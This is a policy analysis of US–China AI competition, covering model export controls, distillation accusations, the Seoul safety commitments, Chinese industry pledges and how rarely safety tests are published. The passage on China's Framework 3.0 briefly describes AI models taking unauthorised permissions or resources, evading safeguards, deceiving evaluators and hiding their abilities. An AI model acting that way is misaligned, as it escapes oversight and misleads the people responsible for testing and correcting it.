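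The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and address them proactively. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model. The order cut off Americans and customers in friendly countries, but made little difference to Chinese companies, which already could not buy Claude.

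On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on exporting models. ChinaTalk reads the draft as requiring a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No Chinese model released by then had reached the computing threshold, but four had passed two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models. The Straits Times describes a much narrower rule, in which a very large or highly ranked model needs a licence only if its developer also trained it on "important data" that could endanger national security if leaked.

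China's Commerce Ministry says its draft export controls aim to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. But the government could later stop granting licences automatically, and the next models will be bigger. Z.ai designed its GLM-5.5 with roughly three trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion.

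The draft also covers company sales. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad.

The United States tried to control the export of model weights before China did. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the most advanced closed models, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models (Simpson Thacher, *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models*, 2025). The Commerce Department said four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

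### The links

Open-weight models are the hardest link to cut. Shivam describes the uncertainty China's draft creates for Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. These businesses could lose access to future releases, but neither government can recall the copies they already have.

Chinese developers' growing foreign revenue is easier to interrupt. China's draft treats deploying a covered model overseas as an export of technology. A Chinese company that runs such a model on its own foreign servers might get an automatic licence, but Z.ai could need fuller permission to offer its next flagship on Amazon's cloud. Amazon could also stop hosting it.

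Moonshot is especially dependent on offshore training. It rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to an unnamed person familiar with its operations, quoted in The Business Times. Its major releases usually come six months apart, and it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The person said Chinese data centres could not make up the difference. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has accused Moonshot of buying servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, The Insider reports.

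Some other developers are less exposed to US curbs on overseas computing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China's technology sector, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Alibaba also relies heavily on offshore data centres, but that others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend processors.

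### The distillation dispute

Distillation is the most disputed link. American developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accepts that the technique is legitimate but objects to competitors collecting Claude's answers in bulk through fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, according to Chen and Zhang's Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026), a post on the Russian technology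 site vc.ru, puts the number of accounts in that campaign at 25,000.

In September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said it had disrupted an effort to extract reasoning it hides from users, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

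Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's improvement came from changes to its architecture. The company thereby denied that distillation explains K3's performance, but did not deny ever collecting Claude's answers. Alibaba had not responded to a Global Times inquiry about the June accusation, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in November.

The Chinese government has said more than the companies have. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments,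 according to an American official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

That article reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that Chinese companies and universities had used American models, including OpenAI's, to produce training data for Qwen and other systems. This is better evidence that distillation is common than the American companies' claims, because it comes from Chinese documents. But much of the evidence concerns smaller models for industry, and the article notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

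It remains unproved how much the best Chinese models gained from training on American models' answers. A count of exchanges does not show how many answers were used in training or how much they helped. If each exchange yields 5,000 tokens (an assumed figure), the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek come to 0.75 billion tokens and the 200 million in Anthropic's September count come to a trillion. Volumes that differ by a factor of more than a thousand are unlikely to have had the same effect. Just Security considers it clear that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", but its evidence is the American developers' own disclosures.

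Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but some such text is on the public web. Other researchers said in July that there was no evidence that Moonshot had distilled K3, and some pointed to its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

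A better test of how much Chinese companies rely on distillation is whether they slow down when it gets harder. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026, and one of The Business Times' unnamed sources said that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Another source said that Moonshot also slowed down and began distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If these accounts are right, distillation matters to both companies. But until the chip rule, Z.ai still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, so the safeguards seem to have delayed it by a month or two at most. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

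Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation mostly hampers post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks and matters most for intermediate releases. Computing power is the main constraint on pretraining, which builds the basic abilities of a new flagship model. This suggests that delays from blocking distillation will be short. The new chip rule will make it harder to tell whether any further delays come from blocked distillation or from limited computing power.

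Distillation probably transfers abilities better than safeguards. Fable 5's protections include separate programs that screen requests, and a competitor cannot copy those by training on the model's answers. Distillation also gives American developers an unusual view of what their Chinese competitors are working on. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

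### One industry or two, by layer

The American and Chinese industries are separating in their access to chips. American developers can buy Nvidia's best processors freely, while Chinese developers face licensing rules even when they rent them abroad. The two home consumer markets are already separate, at least for American products in China. Both industries compete for the same developers in third countries. The harm their models can do also connects them, since an attacker can use a model from one country against targets in the other.

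The same facts can support nearly the opposite conclusion. Chips could connect the two industries, because Moonshot's schedule depends on American hardware and Washington needed a worldwide rule to interfere with it. The industries could be separating in third-country markets, now that Beijing plans to license its largest models and Washington restricts the data centres that serve Chinese companies. The harms could also be separate for a while. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in American models, American safeguards protect everyone until Chinese developers catch up.

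The case for a single industry is strongest on chips, because Moonshot still needs American hardware. VOA quotes Triolo calling 2027 "a critical year" for whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. But this dependence is one-way, and while it lets Washington slow Chinese developers down, it gives American developers no say in how Chinese developers test or release their models.

It is weaker on third-country markets. China's draft leaves online access open and favours granting licences for open-source releases, so developers abroad can still choose between the two blocs. If Beijing refused licences for the next flagship models, Chinese developers would gradually lose market share there, but the models already released would remain available.

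The American lead matters for preventing harm, but available estimates measure it in months. Once an open-weight Chinese model has the same dangerous ability as an American one, safeguards on the American model no longer keep that ability from anyone who can run the Chinese one. Any remaining protection depends on whether the Chinese developer tested its model for that ability before releasing the weights, and on what it did with the result.

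## The Seoul commitments and their Chinese signatories

Three Chinese companies and the leading American developers have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, better known as the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The signatories promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to publish how they do it.

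Chinese developers have joined few other international schemes of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, has outside experts grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also tracks participation in a G7 reporting scheme and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Chinese developers in the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, have submitted nothing to the G7 scheme, which is unsurprising for companies based outside the G7. They have also taken no public position on the EU code.

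### What a signatory promises

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policies, commits each signatory to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and describes what it will do if a model reaches one. If nothing can keep the risk below the threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. It also had to publish a frontier safety framework covering all this by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

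OpenAI's framework is a typical example. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

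The company that makes these promises also chooses the threshold, tests the model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It should consider test results from outside evaluators or its government, but only "as appropriate". The commitments create no secretariat, means of verification or penalties. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments in 2024 but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

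An earlier voluntary promise gave some reason to doubt the Seoul commitments. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry about mandatory rules, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

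The text also limits what one bloc can learn about the other. Companies may keep sensitive details from the public, but should share them with trusted parties such as their home government. Z.ai would therefore share these details with the Chinese government, and OpenAI with the US government. Neither company has to tell the other anything beyond what it publishes, so a missing framework is a bigger problem between the blocs than within either.

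The commitments may also have a loophole, because they apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this exempts the current model of a developer that trails the leaders by a few months. But South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42, which are not among the leading developers, published frameworks anyway.

### Who signed

Sixteen companies initially signed the commitments, including all five leading American developers but only one Chinese company, Z.ai (then called Zhipu). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) claimed that the sixteen represented the world's most significant AI companies, which was an exaggeration given how little of China's industry they included.

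*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) reports that the creators of the commitments approached other Chinese companies about joining before the summit. Singer thinks their absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. To explain the content of a domestic pledge, he suggests that Chinese authorities may have seen fixed red lines as too restrictive when they wanted AI to boost the economy. The same concern could equally explain why companies were reluctant to sign in Seoul.

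On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, the American chipmaker Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic to its list of signatories, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) noticed the change in an updated document, and the technology ministry did not respond to its request for comment. As of June 2026, the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no later additions.

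Seven of the nine leading Chinese developers have not signed the Seoul commitments: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun. Several of them instead signed the AIIA commitments, a domestic pledge that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised in December 2024.

Both developers signed the Seoul commitments in only ten of the 45 possible pairs of one leading American and one leading Chinese developer. Even perfect compliance would have left at least one developer uncovered in each of the other 35 pairs.

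### Z.ai

Z.ai has published no framework, although in a survey response released by the Future of Life Institute (2025) it described its framework as published, with implementation in progress. A year later it told the institute that it had not published one yet. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted Z.ai among the companies without a framework both before and after the 2025 response. That response was therefore either wrong or referred to a document that METR did not recognise.

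Some of Z.ai's other answers are harder to dismiss. In 2025 it said it had a written policy to notify a regulator if testing showed that a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy. If Z.ai's answer is accurate, it has the kind of threshold the Seoul commitments require but has kept it private.

The surveys also covered a demanding safety test in which a developer trains its own model to excel at dangerous tasks before release. This test matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can do the same. OpenAI told the institute that it skipped the test for GPT-5.5 partly because it does not release that model's weights. Z.ai, which usually releases weights, reported in 2025 that it ran the test in five areas, including biological, chemical and cyber risks. In 2026 it listed only one, deception and autonomy.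 Either it is testing more capable models less broadly, or at least one of its answers is unreliable.

The company also reports that it can roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it has tested this. For an open-weight model, the rollback would work only on the copies Z.ai controls.

Z.ai still works near the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI also assessed the model's security and safeguards, which it could do without Z.ai's cooperation because the weights were public. Such tests show what a released model can do, but not which tests Z.ai ran before the release or what result would have stopped it.

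Missing the Seoul deadline had no obvious financial cost for Z.ai. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, almost a year after its framework was due, and local investors applied for about 1,160 times as many shares as were on offer to them, according to Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. It planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on research and development. Investors may never have considered the Seoul promise, which would be a weakness in the commitment because its only sanction is damage to a company's reputation.

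### MiniMax and 01.AI

MiniMax also trains its own models and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It expected to raise about HK$3.8 billion ($490 million) and spend around 90% of it on research and development, according to *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025). MiniMax had published no framework when METR updated its list in December 2025.

In a draft of its listing document, MiniMax warns investors that it could be held liable over the use of its products. The draft describes a lawsuit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed in September 2025, alleging that MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo AI, had copied their characters. Such liability is a serious risk for shareholders, but it is very different from the severe public dangers that a Seoul framework is supposed to address.

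01.AI is a less clear case. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive, founded the company to build open large language models. It later shifted to helping businesses use DeepSeek's models. This is good evidence that it no longer develops frontier models, though it may still be training other models.

The commitments cover only frontier models, so if 01.AI no longer builds them, its missing framework matters little. But its customers now rely on models from DeepSeek, which never signed, so 01.AI's commitments do not apply to the models they use.

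### Who kept the promise to publish

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight include IBM, which only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose document covers AI that runs on devices such as phones.

| Headquarters | Published a framework by December 2025 | Had not published one |
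|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Other countries | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the same totals and stresses that the failure is not specific to Chinese companies. Other companies did fail too, but at a lower rate. All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline and still had no framework ten months later, compared with five of the other seventeen. If the eight companies that failed had been picked at random from the twenty, the chance of all three Chinese companies being among them would be (8 × 7 × 6) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about 5%. With only three Chinese companies, this is suggestive at best.

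The four companies that joined in February 2025 are a fairer comparison because they all had the same short time before the deadline. Magic and Nvidia had frameworks by that December, although Nvidia's was late, while MiniMax and 01.AI had none.

The French developer Mistral is the closest foreign equivalent to Z.ai. Both train their own models and release many of them openly, and neither had published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. Mistral ranked last overall among the nine companies in the index, but it has signed the EU code, which commits developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety and security framework.

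Half of the companies that published a framework still did not keep the whole promise. METR checked the twelve frameworks for capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all three. Amazon's and xAI's, for example, lack conditions for halting development, and Cohere's has none of the three.

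*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found the twelve documents weak against established risk-management practice. A company that adopted the best practice of every other company would score 54%, three times the median, which implies a median of about 18%.

Some of the better frameworks have since become less strict. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, but their promise to stop when a risk cannot be kept below the threshold still applies. No body has the role of deciding whether a revised framework breaks that promise.

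The Seoul commitments also deserve only partial credit for the American frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its own the same year, so for them the commitments largely described what they were already doing. The commitments succeeded more clearly with companies such as Naver and G42, which had no framework before Seoul.

American law has since reinforced the promise to publish. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. A similar New York law takes effect a year later, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators also make frameworks compulsory. They point out that China already requires security assessments before public release, although its rules mainly target harmful content and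 ordinary security problems.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

Singer hoped the Paris summit would be a turning point, with more Chinese companies signing the commitments and publishing frameworks alongside Western companies. Two signed, but no Chinese company published a framework afterwards.

The summits then moved on to other subjects. The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 concern data on how people use AI and the testing of models in more languages. Both are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers have neglected, but neither defines when a model is too dangerous to release. China was nearly absent from the summit. New Delhi therefore did little to add Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments or to press the existing ones for their frameworks.

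### A shared norm or names on a list?

The Chinese signatures could mean that a safety norm crossed from one bloc to the other, or only that three companies signed the commitments.

Z.ai provides the best evidence that safety norms have crossed between the two countries. It signed the Seoul commitments when other Chinese companies that had been asked did not. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed that statement. Singer adds that the AIIA commitments resemble the Seoul text closely enough to have been inspired by it, though they lack its focus on red lines.

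Z.ai may also be following the norm in a way outsiders cannot see. A Chinese company may reasonably regard its regulator, rather than the public, as the audience for its safety plans, and Z.ai's reported notification policy fits this explanation. But the Seoul signatories committed to publishing a safety framework in addition to any private disclosure to governments.

Signing seems to have made little difference to what Chinese companies do. On the index, where an A is worth 4.0, Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.88, and Alibaba, a similar company that did not, scored 0.87. Both received a D− for their safety frameworks. Z.ai scored only slightly higher even though it answered the institute's survey and Alibaba did not, which probably helped Z.ai's score. The reviewers attributed both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to leadership on safety. Because the comparison covers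 only two companies and relies on an advocacy group's panel, it cannot rule out a small effect from signing.

Publication is the part of the promise that outsiders can check most easily, and the three Chinese signatories have so far not fulfilled it. Mistral's record shows that nationality is not the whole explanation, and G42 and Naver show that the practice can spread outside the United States. But none of the three Chinese companies has given American developers a threshold to compare with their own or to hold the company to.

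Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, will be a good test of whether the promise the company made in 2024 has started to influence what it does. Publishing its thresholds and test results before releasing the model would show that it has. If Z.ai releases the weights without them, as it did with GLM-5.2, American developers will again have to learn what the model can do by testing it after anyone can download it.

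## Safety pledges inside Chinese industry

Most leading Chinese developers have signed a domestic safety pledge. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of technology companies, released its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* with 17 initial signatories. They include seven of the nine leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Z.ai and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine. Of those seven, only Z.ai and MiniMax have also signed the Seoul commitments. The other two leading developers, Moonshot and StepFun, appear on neither list.

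### How an industry pledge is made

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, convenes the alliance under the ministry's guidance. In 2019 and 2020, working groups under CAICT officials wrote recommendations on AI and an industry self-discipline pledge. According to Singer, this work became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in 2022 and 2023. CAICT and the alliance can therefore draft a pledge that companies sign and a regulator later turns partly into law.

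The AIIA commitments count as self-regulation under the OECD's broad definition, which lets firms share the work with a government. The signatories also call them self-regulation, and no law required them to sign. The state has left much of AI safety to the companies. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one of two expert proposals for a Chinese AI law, says China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In her account, cited in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on companies reporting promptly to the government.

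The alternative view is that the ministry is testing a regulation before it becomes law. Its institute convenes the drafters, and Singer notes that Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. A company that expects a law also has a reason to sign early, because it may get a say in the details.

The AIIA commitments have not become law, but it is too soon to count that against the second view. The earlier pledges took roughly two to three years to become rules, and the same delay would put a new rule between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. But there are only two precedents, and pledges that never become law attract less attention than those that do.

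The drafting process resembles the start of state regulation, but the resulting commitments are so far closer to a set of individual promises. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text doesn't assign anyone to check on them and sets no penalty for a breach. The companies therefore neither apply the rules to one another, as industry self-regulation requires, nor answer to a regulator for breaking them.

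If CAICT, the ministry's institute, decides what goes into a pledge, an American developer that wants Chinese companies to adopt a safety practice has to convince CAICT as well as the companies.

### The AIIA commitments and the Seoul text

The Chinese pledge has six clauses. They overlap with the Seoul text, as reproduced by AGORA, on testing, internal responsibility and transparency.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
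|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models before a release or update | Red-team frontier models for severe and novel threats |
| Responsibility | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
| Public information | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and potential risks | Publish a safety framework; report capabilities, limits and suitable uses |
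| Data | Watch for poisoned training data; encrypt operational data and restrict access | No specific promise |
| Infrastructure | Run regular penetration tests; plan for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights |
| Open release | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" | No specific promise |
| Risk thresholds | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Set and explain thresholds for intolerable risk |
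| Stopping | No promise | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above a threshold |
| AI-generated content | No promise | Help users recognise AI-made audio and images |
| Models covered | AI models in general | Frontier models only |

The Seoul and AIIA pledges overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Both groups of signatories promise red-teaming, but the Seoul signatories aim it at severe threats, while the AIIA signatories prioritize how reliably a large model understands, reasons and makes decisions, and how it performs in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could test a medical chatbot thoroughly under the Chinese pledge without checking whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

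The "realistic safety risk baselines" are the closest thing to a threshold in the Chinese text, but companies don't have to publish them or say what they will do if a model exceeds one. So an outsider who found a dangerous ability in a signatory's model could not point to a limit that the company had promised to keep.

The Chinese pledge goes further on other subjects. Its data and infrastructure clauses cover poisoned training data, leaks of users' information and attacks on the systems that run a model. The Seoul signatories' security promise mainly covers theft of unreleased weights, which matters less to a company that plans to publish them. Only the Chinese signatories promise safeguards for open-source projects, although the text lets them decide which safeguards are appropriate.

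Because it covers AI models in general, the Chinese pledge also avoids the Seoul text's possible loophole for developers that trail the leaders.

Some gaps in the Chinese pledge may exist because the law already covers them. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that China has binding requirements for labelling content and reporting incidents, which could explain why the signatories do not promise to label AI-made audio and images. China has no equivalent law on dangerous capabilities, so existing law does not explain why the pledge lacks a promise to stop.

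### What the signatories did next

DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the commitments, according to a reader's comment under *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). The comment links to a CAICT web page on the commitments. If the account is right, these companies reported on their promises within seven months, whereas none of the three Chinese Seoul signatories ever published its framework. But the companies were describing their own work, and the comment is weak evidence of how much they disclosed.

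The same commenter disputes the article's account of a second round of commitments. Elmgren and his co-authors write that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research institutions, reissued the commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. They found it conspicuous that DeepSeek and some other important companies were absent. The commenter calls this "highly misleading" and says the document was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign.

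DeepSeek's absence is significant only if other companies signed. Elmgren and colleagues imply that others did, since they say "some" key companies were missing, but they give no list of signatories. Until someone produces one, the episode is poor evidence either that DeepSeek backed away from its promises or that Chinese companies accepted stronger ones.

CAICT has tested the signatories' models as well as collecting their pledges. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, describes the tests as detailed assessments of models that write code.

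CAICT rated 11 of the 15 models medium or high risk, so it was not simply approving whatever its members submitted. But Ding notes that CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models. A competitor that learns two of the 15 models are high-risk, but not which ones, can't put pressure on the companies responsible. CAICT may therefore know much more about each signatory's safety than the signatories know about one another's.

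A later CAICT report describes a Chinese reasoning model, also unnamed, whose rate of harmful output rose by 200%, or tripled, when testers tried to provoke it. How alarming that is depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 3% would be far less alarming than one from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with the payments company Ant Group, CAICT did name the model, DeepSeek's R1, and found that 6% of the reasoning R1 wrote out before answering touched on sensitive categories.

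For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. Companies with weak models can choose not to register. The tests cover a wide range of subjects, including smartphones and software-development platforms, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A company could therefore earn a certificate without being tested for the severe risks in the Seoul text.

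One Chinese institution has written the kind of framework that Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI promised in Seoul. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, published a framework for managing frontier risks. They also tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step, but judge Chinese work of this kind far less developed than British and American work. Chinese companies that want to write a framework now have a domestic example to follow, so they have less excuse to reject the format as foreign.

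### Framework 3.0 and the Wuzhen convention

The Chinese government's description of AI risks has moved closer to the one American developers use. On 14 September 2026, a national cybersecurity standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to the news site Arab48, the framework warns of models that obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. It also discusses the damage an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, can do if its operator fails to isolate or monitor it.

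The previous version was much vaguer about remedies. Version 2.0, from 2025, acknowledged that open-source models could help criminals train malicious ones. It recommended that developers better assess how security flaws spread from those models, a response Carnegie Endowment (2025) called unsatisfying.

Version 3.0 still does not create mandatory duties that grow with a model's capabilities, according to SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm. The regulator seems to prefer it this way. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws. Developers therefore remain free to decide whether to test for deception, although the framework describes in detail how a model might deceive its testers.

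Two months later, on 4 November 2026, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi, launched another pledge, a self-discipline convention on AI agents, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Four concern trust, security, internal governance and user protection. The other four promote agents by building shared infrastructure, making them work together, spreading them through industry and widening access.

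The founding companies did accept oversight by industry associations and the public, which is more specific than the "all stakeholders" in the AIIA commitments. If an association inspected its members, the scheme would be much closer to genuine self-regulation. However, ChinaTechNews mentions no inspections or penalties, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a poor record while it lacked them.

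### What companies publish about their tests

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had a result available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* does not explain how it classified the remaining 13.

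The count includes 741 models built for products and 116 research models, according to Arab48. The researchers recorded each model's release date, licence and whether its weights were public, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a result if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a named model, such as on harmful output, privacy, resistance to attacks or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had tested or trained a model for safety.

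These rules exclude much of what Chinese companies say about safety. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it red-teams its models throughout development, and it advises limiting agents' permissions and requiring human approval for significant operations. Such statements describe a process but don't let a reader check whether a particular model passed its tests.

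The percentages also depend on how many versions a company releases. SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest would score 12.5%, even if the other seven were weaker and posed little danger. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by these figures because companies name and divide their releases differently.

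The search may also have missed some disclosures, such as reports companies filed with CAICT in July 2025, which would not necessarily appear in a model card or technical report. SemiAnalysis stresses that companies may have run tests privately, so the count measures only the testing that outsiders can verify.

A low score also does not prove that a company broke its pledge. The AIIA signatories promised to test their models, disclose their safety measures and inform the public of potential risks, but not to publish the result of each test. A company could therefore keep every promise and still contribute nothing to the 31.

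The timing is more worrying than the total, because the results for 22 of the 31 models came out only after launch, when any model whose weights were already public could no longer be withdrawn.

SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American developers, and nobody appears to have counted their releases by the same rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models, but if every size and version were counted, the share with a report could also be low, so 3.6% should not be compared with an assumed American figure near 100%.

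The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control together. This finding does not depend on what counts as a release. American developers therefore lack the information they would most want about a Chinese competitor's flagship model.

Some people inside Chinese companies want more disclosure. Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write an article in *Science* that urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that they also favoured a more cautious approach to frontier models, given the risk of extreme misuse of open-source models. Their co-authors included the lead drafters of both expert proposals for an AI law, so the idea has support among people who advise on regulation.

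### How the companies compare

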